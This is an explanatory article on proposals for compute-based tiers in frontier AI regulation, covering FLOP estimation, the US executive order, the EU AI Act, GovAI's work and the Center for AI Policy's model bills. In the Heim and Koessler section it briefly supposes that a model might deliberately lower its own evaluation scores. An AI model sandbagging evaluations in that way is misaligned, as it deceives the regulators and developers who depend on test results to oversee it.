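# Think tank proposals for graduated compute tiers in frontier AI regulation

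## Training compute, and the difference between one threshold and several

Graduated compute tiers are a proposed way of regulating advanced artificial intelligence, in which a developer's duties rise in steps with the amount of computation used to train its model. The developer of a mid-sized model might only have to file a report, while the developer of one of the largest might need outside testing or a permit. Researchers at think tanks and advocacy groups have drafted several versions, mainly for the United States. They disagree about whether the amount of computation should determine which safeguards a developer owes or only identify the models that deserve a closer look.

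### Counting the operations

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. During training, developers feed the model text in small pieces called tokens (a short word, or part of a longer one), and a program repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the text a little better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or one multiplication. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is a different quantity, measured in operations per second.

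For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting the arithmetic operations for each parameter on each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. It then works backwards through the model to find how the error depends on each parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, the formula includes only those active parameters.

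Take three invented models.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3×10^24 FLOP |
| B | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6×10^25 FLOP |
| C | 2 trillion | 30 trillion | 3.6×10^26 FLOP |

A's training compute is 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3×10^24 FLOP. C has five times B's parameters and twice its training text, so it uses ten times the compute. The sizes are realistic. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B used 3.8×10^25 FLOP, close to B, and that xAI's Grok-3 used 4.6×10^26, somewhat more than C.

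Another way to calculate total training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run, and the share of that speed the developer achieved. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the European Commission, covers both methods and calls for a standard method.

A standard would have to specify which computation counts toward the total. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage of training on a broad range of text. The EU's rules also count later fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data, which can put a model over a threshold. Model A's main run is below 10^25 FLOP, but if its developer spent another 4×10^24 on those extra stages, the EU total would be 1.03×10^25. Inference compute, the computation a finished model uses when it answers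 or acts, is not counted. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing compute rules, found none that attaches a duty to it.

### Three designs

The simplest law has one compute threshold and one set of duties. If legislators set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, C's developer must meet every duty in the statute, while the developers of A and B have none.

A tiered law has several thresholds, and a developer's duties increase at each one. Suppose the thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 operations of training compute. The developer of a model below 10^25 might have no duties. The developer of a model between the two thresholds might have to register it and report its safety tests, and the developer of a model above 10^26 might need an outside audit and a permit before release.

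A single threshold can also serve as an initial filter, with other tests deciding which duties follow. C crosses the threshold, so its developer has to run capability evaluations to see whether the model can break into a company's network or help a novice make a pathogen. If it can do neither, the duties may end there. Two models with the same training compute can therefore have very different obligations, which cannot happen when compute alone decides. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* favours this approach.

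### Why have several lines?

The argument for proportionate rules is that models trained with more compute tend to be able to do more, including more that is dangerous, so it seems reasonable to ask more of their developers. Training compute also tends to reflect a developer's budget. When *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper on how statutes can draw these lines, was written, a training run above 10^26 FLOP cost more than $100 million. A company with that budget can afford a safety team, but a university laboratory usually cannot. A law with several tiers can exempt the laboratory without also exempting every developer in between.

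Compute thresholds can also give a regulator notice before there is a model to test, because a developer can work out the compute of a planned run from the formula above. A lower tier also lets the regulator get to know a company while it is building something like B, before it starts on C.

Tiers also reduce the jump in obligations at any one threshold. If a single heavy set of duties applies at 10^26 FLOP, a training run of 9.9×10^25 FLOP carries no obligations and a run 2% larger carries all of them, so a developer near the threshold has an obvious reason to stop short. Splitting the duties across several thresholds weakens that incentive at each one, but it also creates more thresholds where the incentive exists.

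A drawback of having several thresholds is that legislators have to justify each one. Training compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and *Legal Considerations* warns that definitions built from layers of proxies tend to drift away from their purpose. If a single threshold only determines which models are examined, the proxy can be fairly rough, since a mistake means one needless examination or one missed. A tiered law needs a more reliable proxy, because legislators have to decide from compute alone that a model like B warrants a report and a model like C warrants a permit.

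The evidence does not support fine distinctions between compute tiers. As training compute rises, a model's average prediction error falls smoothly, but its practical abilities can improve in jumps. Smaller versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance rose sharply at about 2×10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps result from how the tests are scored. Even if they are right, we still would not know how much compute it takes to train a model that can help with, say, a biological weapon.

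Compute figures are also less precise than they look. Developers know roughly how much compute they used, but outsiders often have to guess. When Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores and checked the results against models with known totals, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Regulators mostly take the developer's word, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of how they might verify it. Thresholds a factor of ten apart can still separate models despite errors of the size Epoch AI found, but thresholds a factor of two or three apart probably can't, at least where the regulator has no access to the developer's records.

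Fixed thresholds also go out of date, because over time they catch too many models and miss some that matter. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the largest runs grow tenfold roughly every 17 months, and a tier meant for a handful of exceptional models fills up with ordinary ones. Meanwhile, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. On those figures, a developer could match C with less than 10^26 FLOP after about 17 months, and the new model would fall below the threshold.

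California's legislators ran into both problems with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. To avoid missing efficient models, the version that passed the state senate in May covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and any model that could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The final version dropped the performance test and covered only models above the compute threshold that had also cost more than $100 million to train, so that cheap models would be exempt. A state agency could have reset the compute threshold from 2027, but changing the cost threshold would have required a new statute. SB 1047 had one main threshold, but a tiered law raises the same choices at every threshold, and moving one also changes the range of the tiers on either side.

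Early notice seems the strongest argument for tiers, because it requires only that developers can calculate compute in advance. The argument from proportion requires compute to track danger closely, and the evidence for that is thin. This suggests that extra tiers are easier to defend when they carry light duties, such as registration, than when they determine who needs a permit.

### The American line: 10^26

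Two official thresholds have shaped the debate. President Biden set the first on 30 October 2023 in Executive Order 14110, which introduced reporting duties for companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order's main definition was broad. It covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

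A company cannot easily tell in advance whether its model fits that description, so the order set interim rules until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical conditions. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. They also had to report very large computing clusters, with a threshold of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would finish training model C in about six weeks.

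The order's interim rule for general-purpose models set a single threshold, 10^26 operations, with a single set of duties. The developer of model C would have had to report, unlike the developers of A and B. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, but many later laws and bills use the same figure to define a frontier model.

### The European line: 10^25

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to a tiered law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the basic duties apply to providers of all general-purpose AI models, who must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from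 text. That figure is only indicative, so the rules may exclude a narrow model above it or cover a versatile one below it.

The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk because it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The provider must then evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Crossing the threshold adds more duties for providers of open-source models, because they also lose an exemption from some of the basic paperwork.

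A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue in the same notice that its model doesn't belong in the category, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also place a model in the category when its compute is below the threshold. So although the Act has two compute figures, with more duties at the higher one, neither figure alone determines which duties apply. Model A is subject to the basic duties. Models B and C are both subject to the full set, although C used ten times as much compute as B.

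The threshold is still 10^25 at the end of 2026, after a year and a half of pressure to change it. In July 2025 the journalist Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms. Raising it to 10^26, as some experts recommend, would free B from the extra duties but not C. In February 2026 a LexisNexis legal news summary, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities, while work on the criteria for designating models individually had slipped down the list. The Commission had still not committed to a change by April, Bertuzzi (2026) noted in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

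Legislators amended the AI Act in 2026 but left the presumption at 10^25, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the text as of 27 July 2026. The Commission must adjust the figure when technology makes that necessary, but the Act gives no formula for doing so. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to back the threshold by fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By late November, its AI Office had begun its first enforcement actions.

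### How many models are above the lines

EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2023, when very few models exceeded it. One that did was OpenAI's GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI has since identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the threshold, in a list that stops in mid-2025. Only two of them, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and the Claude Opus 4 figure is speculative. Epoch AI elsewhere lists a third model above 10^26, Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP.

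These counts are minimums. Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models above the lower threshold, and it had no numerical estimate for several of the strongest models on its list, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In April 2026 Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months. Probably more than fifty models are therefore above that threshold by now, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The number above 10^26 is harder to estimate because developers at that scale rarely publish their training compute.

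## GovAI's proposal: compute as a first filter

Much of the case for using training compute as a first filter comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford. Its researchers led a broad proposal for regulating frontier models in July 2023, three months before President Biden's executive order on AI. In 2024 two of them published a paper on compute thresholds alone.

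### Duties that follow assessed risk

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) has 24 listed authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. It defines a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The word "could" matters because many of the proposed duties apply before anyone knows what the model can do.

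The paper names three problems with such models. The "unexpected capabilities problem" is that abilities can appear without warning, even after release. For example, users found that telling a model to reason step by step improved its answers. The "deployment safety problem" is that people keep finding ways around a released model's safeguards. The "proliferation problem" is that models spread. Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted copies on public websites.

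For these reasons, Anderljung and colleagues want regulation to begin while a model is still in development. They propose three building blocks: a process for writing safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and a way to enforce the standards. Enforcement could range from voluntary certification to fines or licences. They would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, and thought that requiring them for the models of 2023 could be excessive.

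The safety standards are mostly about testing. Developers would assess each model for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably it does what its user or developer intends. They would bring in outside experts, use the results to decide whether and how to release the model, and keep checking it afterwards, perhaps with a lighter assessment every three months.

The proposal does contain graded duties, which depend on the results of this testing:

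| Result of the assessment | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that can summarise scientific literature but has no new insights | Limits on sharing the model with high-risk parties, and close monitoring for perhaps a year |
| Severe risk in some uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Identity checks on users, limits on fine-tuning, bans on some uses |
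| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release, protection against theft, possibly deletion |

Compute has a much smaller role. Anderljung and colleagues suggest it as a first way to find models that might be dangerous, and mention 10^26 FLOP as an example in a footnote and an appendix. They say they have no definite recommendation. Under their scheme, the developers of models B and C could fall in the same row of the table despite the tenfold difference in training compute.

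The appendix does include a suggestion that resembles a compute tier, which is to set minimal requirements for the open release of models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount. The reason is that someone could download an open model from just below the threshold and train it further. With a threshold of 10^26, these requirements might affect models A and B.

### What compute is good for

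Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, examine the filter itself. They list six useful features of training compute:

- It tends to rise with a model's capabilities, and so with its risks.
- It is easy to measure.
- It is hard to circumvent, because a developer who cuts it will usually get a worse model.
- Developers can estimate it before training and know it before release.
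- Outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design. A cloud company, for example, knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long.
- It tracks cost. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, ten times the cost of a run of 10^25, so a high threshold spares small developers.

Capability evaluations are a better indicator of danger than training compute but do worse on most of the other criteria. Nobody can run one until a model exists. Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder than showing that it has one, and a developer, or even the model itself, might deliberately lower the results. The paper compares eleven possible metrics and gives training compute only a medium mark for its correlation with risk but the top mark on the other five criteria.

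That medium mark reflects the three links between compute and risk. The link from compute to loss, a model's average prediction error, is fairly strong and follows measured regularities called scaling laws. The link from loss to capability is weaker because of the apparent jumps in ability and because larger models have done worse than smaller ones on a few tasks. The link from capability to risk depends on much that lies outside the model. A model that finds software flaws may help defenders more than attackers, and the harm from an attack depends on how well institutions cope with it. Errors at all three links affect a regulator's estimate of risk from compute, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

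### Cheap duties for a crude measure

Heim and Koessler divide the design of a rule into five questions for policymakers: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, where to set the threshold, and what to require of developers whose models exceed it. Their sample answers, in order, are large-scale societal harm, advanced general-purpose models, training compute, 10^26 operations, and reporting, evaluation and risk assessment.

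Heim and Koessler propose that crude metrics should trigger light, provisional duties, while metrics that track risk more closely can trigger burdensome, final ones. Other things being equal, stricter duties also need a higher threshold, so that fewer developers face them.

GovAI's proposal does not define multiple compute tiers, but its rule leaves room for them. A law could require notification above 10^25 FLOP and capability evaluations above 10^26. The developer of B would file a report, and the developer of C would also have to run tests. If C is harmless, its developer would pay for unnecessary tests, but the results would reveal the mistake. If the law instead barred C from release because of its compute, the developer could lose the entire product, and no step in the procedure would reveal the mistake.

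*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds on similar grounds. If a registration rule covers the wrong companies, they do some unnecessary paperwork, but restrictions on how developers may release a model need a careful weighing of costs and benefits, and criteria that the regulator can change.

Heim and Koessler allow some exceptions. Compute alone can trigger precautionary safeguards, such as protection against theft, because waiting for test results would leave the model exposed during training. The developer should be able to drop these measures if the model proves safe. Compute alone can also determine whether a duty applies when the threshold is so high that it affects only a handful of rich companies. Their example is a requirement that the largest cloud providers check their customers' identities.

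The EU's duty to reduce systemic risk appears to go further, since a compute threshold can trigger it. Heim and Koessler wanted the AI Act's code of practice to make the required safeguards depend on evaluation results.

GovAI's proposal also sorts models into three tiers, which carry no separate duties but show where a regulator could set a single threshold. In mid-2024 it put models below the frontier at 10^24 to 10^25 operations, those at the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26, and those above it at 10^26 to 10^27. A regulator concerned only with unprecedented models would set the threshold at 10^26 and cover only the top tier. One that also wanted to check the strongest existing models would choose 10^25 and cover the middle tier too. A very cautious regulator would choose 10^24 and cover all three tiers, including many models that later turn out to be harmless.

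### Moving the threshold

Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold over time, but Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise it. Regulators may learn that the models just above the threshold are safe, or society may get better at defending itself.

Cheaper chips also bring more small companies over the threshold. The amount of computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. Lower prices do not make a model with a given amount of training compute any safer, so a regulator who raises the threshold for this reason accepts more risk in exchange for a lighter regulatory burden. Algorithmic efficiency can also be a reason to raise the threshold, since it puts powerful models within reach of startups and universities that would struggle to comply.

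A law can set a fixed threshold and tell a regulator to revise it, or it can tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of that run's compute. Heim later helped write a study for the European Commission that leans towards a threshold that moves with the frontier. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and reviewing it twice a year. The threshold would probably have to keep rising, because the median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* is that 81 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028.

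The drawback is that a model as capable as last year's best can fall below the new threshold. Erben and colleagues would deal with these models in other ways, such as having the Commission use its power to designate them individually, and would lower the threshold only as a last resort.

Effective compute is a seemingly neater solution that accounts for better algorithms. It is the amount of compute an older method would have needed to match a training run's performance. If new methods need only a third as much compute, a run of 5×10^25 FLOP counts as 1.5×10^26.

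Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now. The figure depends on which measure of performance the regulator chooses. If the regulator chooses loss, effective compute is no better a guide to risk than ordinary training compute, although it appears to be better. If the regulator chooses a benchmark, developers can game the test. Nobody can calculate effective compute reliably before training, and checking it may require access to a company's trade secrets. Heim and Koessler think it is more useful inside companies, which can use it to decide when to run safety checks.

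### Reinforcement learning

Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only the compute used in pre-training, the main training run. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Other companies may also fine-tune the same model many times, and recounting the compute for every version would be a heavy burden.

They knew that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, and suggested that regulators leave a roughly tenfold safety margin. But they thought post-training was unlikely to let models "leapfrog" several generations.

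The 1% figure soon became outdated. Later in 2024, OpenAI announced o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek then used about 20% of its R1 model's training compute for post-training. Erben and colleagues say they probably would not have predicted this a year earlier.

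Their study drops the rule of counting only the main training run and instead counts all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, plus computation that uses the current model to produce its own training material. The second kind can be much larger. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used roughly 500 times as much computation to choose each move as to learn from it.

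Counting all compute can put a model like A above the EU threshold, but compute remains a flawed proxy because a little post-training can add a lot of capability. Heim and Koessler saw the small amount of compute needed for fine-tuning as a reason to leave it out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) lists that same small requirement among the threats to compute thresholds. Another threat is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one and gets similar abilities with much less compute.

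### Inference compute

Inference compute is a harder problem, since a developer can increase it without any further training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for converting it into equivalent pre-training compute, with both quantities measured in powers of ten:

effective powers of ten = powers of ten of pre-training + 0.7 × powers of ten of extra inference

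Suppose a company runs model A with 100 times its usual inference compute. Those two extra powers of ten are equivalent to 1.4 powers of ten in pre-training compute, or a factor of about 25. Model A would then perform roughly like a model trained with 1.6×10^26 FLOP, although its training compute is still 6.3×10^24 FLOP.

The rule is rough because extra inference helps most with long tasks and with problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Many techniques also stop helping after a point, and the extra computation adds to the cost of every run. But developers have been pushing those limits back. OpenAI showed o3 making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. Ord thought deep research, an OpenAI tool based on o3, might already outperform a model pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP.

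By September 2026, *Beyond Training* had rejected the claim that training compute determines capability at the frontier. It suggests that if a model needs 10^26 FLOP of training to do a task in one pass, a model that makes many attempts might need only 10^24. These figures are illustrative and the paper reports no experiment behind them, but they are consistent with Ord's rule.

The forecast about leapfrogging has therefore held up poorly, at least for tasks where long reasoning helps. In partial defence of Heim and Koessler, they were mainly comparing models with each other, and some enhancements work better on larger models. A model trained with 100 times as much compute may keep its lead if both developers use the same techniques. A threshold that follows the frontier depends only on that ranking. But 10^26 no longer indicates the same level of danger as it did, which undermines a threshold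 fixed at that amount of compute.

Ord considers two fixes. A regulator could count inference compute toward the threshold, but then the same model might be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Alternatively, it could keep the 10^26 threshold and add a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference. Model A would be covered if it had been through such training. Ord cautions that this would make the law more complicated and its boundaries less clear.

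### Is compute too poor a proxy?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, is listed as an author on the 2023 proposal, but a year later she argued against compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so she expected that hard-coded thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. She also objected that thresholds ignore what people can get out of a model after training.

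In a short reply, Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy and cite her on the point. But they argue that she overlooks its practical advantages, misdescribes the existing laws, and pays too little attention to what a threshold is for. A threshold that only selects models for testing does not have to measure risk accurately.

This answers only half of the objection. If the initial filter selects a harmless model, the evaluations will clear it. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because its developer may never have to test it. Better algorithms, distillation and heavy use of inference all make such misses more likely. Heim and Koessler would add other metrics as compute becomes less reliable, but most of the better ones are unavailable before training. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments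 have agencies that can evaluate models well.

A regulator can reduce the number of misses by lowering the threshold. The rule about light duties permits this if the lower threshold requires only registration. Registration would not show what model A can do with a hundred times more inference compute, but the regulator would at least know that the model exists and which company to ask.

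## The Center for AI Policy's model law: four levels of concern

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, wrote a complete bill for Congress to use as a template. It announced the bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, on 9 April 2024 in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Under the bill, a new federal agency would sort AI systems into four levels of concern and issue permits for the more dangerous ones. *RTFB*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports regulating frontier models, goes through the bill section by section, quotes its main definitions, and raises many objections.

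### What puts a model at each level

**Low-concern** systems have no capabilities likely to pose major security risks. The bill initially classifies a system as low-concern if its final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP. Developers of these systems have no duties under the bill.

**Medium-concern systems** have a small chance of acquiring a dangerous capability. One might speed up the development of bioweapons if it turned out somewhat more powerful than its developer expected. A system starts at this level if its final training run used at least 10^24 FLOP and it meets none of the criteria for a higher level. Before training, the developer must register a plan that gives the system's purpose, maximum compute, and training location. The developer must then test the system every month on a list of benchmarks.

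**High concern.** These systems have at least one capability that could pose major security risks, or are "at or very near the frontier of AI development". If a medium-concern system scores 80% on any listed benchmark, it moves up to this level, and the developer must report the result, stop training, and get permits before going further.

The bill does not define the **extremely high concern** level. The agency would have 12 months from the bill's passage to write a definition and 30 months to write the rules for deployment.

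In Mowshowitz's reading, compute decides only the boundary between low and medium concern. The definition of high concern he quotes contains no compute figure, and he mentions no amount of training compute that would by itself put a model in that tier. The bill largely fits GovAI's rule that crude measures should trigger only light duties, since crossing 10^24 FLOP leads to paperwork and testing, while permits depend on what the model can do.

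Models A, B and C all used more than 10^24 FLOP, so none is low-concern. Model A, at 6.3×10^24, would start at medium concern and stay there unless it reached 80% on a benchmark or showed a dangerous capability. Model B, at 3.6×10^25, would probably have been high-concern in 2024, because the largest models of the time were not much bigger. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest of 2023, used about 5×10^25. Model C used seven times as much compute as Gemini Ultra and would have been high-concern too.

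The frontier has since moved past B. If B had no dangerous capability and scored below 80% on every benchmark, a regulator applying the same definition today could classify it as medium concern.

The benchmark rule handles algorithmic improvements better than a compute threshold does. If a new method let a developer match B's performance with a quarter of the compute, the new model would get the same scores and be subject to the same permit requirements. But the rule doesn't cover efficient models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP, because their developers don't have to run the tests.

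It also depends on the choice of benchmarks. A score of 80% on a general knowledge exam is weak evidence of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Under the bill, a developer that deliberately lowers its model's scores commits a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year in jail, but Mowshowitz thought it should be a felony.

### Four permits for high-concern systems

A developer of a high-concern system needs a separate permit for each stage of its work:

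| Permit | What it covers | Some of what the agency would assess |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One specific collection of machines | Identity checks on customers, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft |
| Training | One system, with the features listed in the application | The most capable the system is meant to become and why that is safe, the compute budget, plans for halting if it develops unexpectedly |
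| Model weights | Possession of one set of trained parameters | Protection against theft, limits on who has access, how dangerous the weights are |
| Deployment | The final version, for a specific set of users | Evidence that the system behaves as intended, plans for monitoring it and shutting it down, whether it could help with bioweapons or copy itself |

For a training permit, the developer has to commit to a maximum amount of compute and a schedule. The agency could also limit compute as a condition of approval. This could be a useful control on a training run, but it doesn't affect the system's level of concern.

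A panel of three randomly chosen officials, whom the bill calls "AI Judges", would score each application within 60 days. A developer could take a rejection to an appeals board and then to the courts. A developer that substantially changed the model, the hardware or the group of users would have to apply again.

Specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars, weather forecasting and fraud detection, would have a fast track using a form of less than two pages. Mowshowitz was uneasy about some of the other examples, especially image generators, and thought eligibility should depend on what a system can do. Jules Robins, who read the bill at Mowshowitz's request, saw a related gap, since a system built for a narrow task, such as predicting supply and demand, might pick up broad abilities.

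### Objections to the 2024 bill

Mowshowitz thought the 10^24 FLOP threshold was too low. It is a hundredth of the figure in President Biden's executive order. At the chip prices Heim and Koessler used, a 10^24 FLOP run would have cost about $700,000, which many startups and some universities could afford. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, counts 19 models above 10^24 FLOP in 2023 but only four above 10^25. The low threshold is easier to defend for registration than for monthly testing, which a small laboratory would have to repeat throughout a training run.

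The lack of a definition for the top level is a bigger gap. The bill lists factors for the agency to consider, including whether a developer has mathematical proof that its system is safely aligned and whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz expected that no system powerful enough for this level could pass, so the level would amount to a ban. Without a definition, nobody can tell whether the ban would start much too early or much too late. Until the agency wrote one, even an exceptionally dangerous system would go through the ordinary permit process.

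Other critics objected to how much discretion the agency would have. Its panels could consider an applicant's reputation, so a developer that followed every rule might still be refused. Mowshowitz worried that officials could favour insiders or shut out a company the government disliked. He also saw the case for discretion, since a determined developer can get around fixed technical rules, and preventing that would require much stricter rules for everyone. He wanted the bill to make more of the scoring criteria firm requirements.

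Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called the bill the most authoritarian piece of technology legislation he had read in his career. He pointed to its section on rulemaking. Normally, when Congress rejects a federal rule, the agency cannot issue one that is substantially the same. Under the bill, a rule would count as different if the agency changed one important threshold by 20%. If Congress rejected a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the agency could then set it at 8×10^23. Mowshowitz agreed with Chilson about this provision and wanted it removed.

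Chilson also criticised the bill in *Reason*, a libertarian magazine. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, replied in a letter to the editor that the bill explicitly exempts harmless systems such as weather forecasting models. That seems to overstate the exemption a little if their developers still have to file the fast-track form, though the form is short.

Chilson had claimed that open-source projects would have to track their users. Green-Lowe answered that such projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly. That answer doesn't settle the matter, because the deployment criteria include plans for tracing a system's use and shutting it down, and nobody can do either reliably once the weights are public. Mowshowitz, who supports strict rules for open-source models, concluded that a high-concern model with open weights could not reasonably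 pass.

Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called the scheme an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". In American law, a prior restraint is a government measure that blocks speech before publication, and courts rarely allow one. The objection depends on whether training or releasing a model counts as speech. Mowshowitz replied that Cato makes this kind of complaint about so many bills that it carries little information. That may be fair, but it doesn't answer the legal objection. The objection is strongest against the permits, since registering a plan does not stop anyone from training a model.

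### The 2025 version

In April 2025 the Center for AI Policy (2025) released a new, much narrower version, the Responsible AI Act. It covers only the largest general-purpose systems and exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training. This threshold is based on the developer's spending rather than the compute used for a particular model, though the bill's definition of a frontier model still uses 10^26 FLOP in some cases.

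At the same chip prices, training model C would have cost about $250 million. If its developer trained nothing else that year, the developer would probably be exempt, even though C would have needed permits under the 2024 bill. A richer company that trained an identical model could be covered. The change exempts startups and universities, but it also exempts a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply.

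The new bill would also require independent private auditors to confirm that a developer's safeguards were adequate before it could get a deployment permit. A federal office would review the auditors' work. Green-Lowe said in May 2025 that the Center wanted a more "Republican-friendly" scheme with less bureaucracy. He also argued that compulsory audits would give evaluators more bargaining power, since companies that hire them voluntarily can limit their access or rush them.

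The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) describes the bill as ambitious by the standards of Congress but close to the minimum needed to protect humanity. The center has since run out of money and stopped most of its work, but it still offers to review draft bills.

### How fixed thresholds fill up

Kumar and Manning forecast what would happen to a law with fixed compute thresholds. They projected that the total computing power available for AI would grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training released models, and divided that share among large and small models in roughly the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions to get a range of outcomes.

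These are their median forecasts for the total number of models above each threshold at the end of the year:

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 90% range for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45–148 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 | 9–56 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0–8 |

A tier that starts at 10^27 FLOP would be almost empty at the end of 2026 and hold about 27 models two years later. The lower tiers also grow, adding more models each year than the year before. Under the Center's 2024 bill, every model in the table would be at least medium-concern.

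Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches a similar figure with a different method, which starts from how much companies invest in their largest training runs. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data. The database leaves out many smaller models, so the true numbers are probably higher, especially for low thresholds.

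Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could respond either by lightening the duties for less risky models while hiring more regulators, or by exempting some models from the rules altogether. The first option is an argument for tiers, but the Center's 2025 bill is closer to the second.

The 2024 bill let the agency revise its definitions and required it to review the high-concern thresholds every year. But Mowshowitz noticed that in this review the agency had to consider only whether the thresholds were adequate. He wanted it to consider whether they were still necessary too, so that it would have a reason to relax them.

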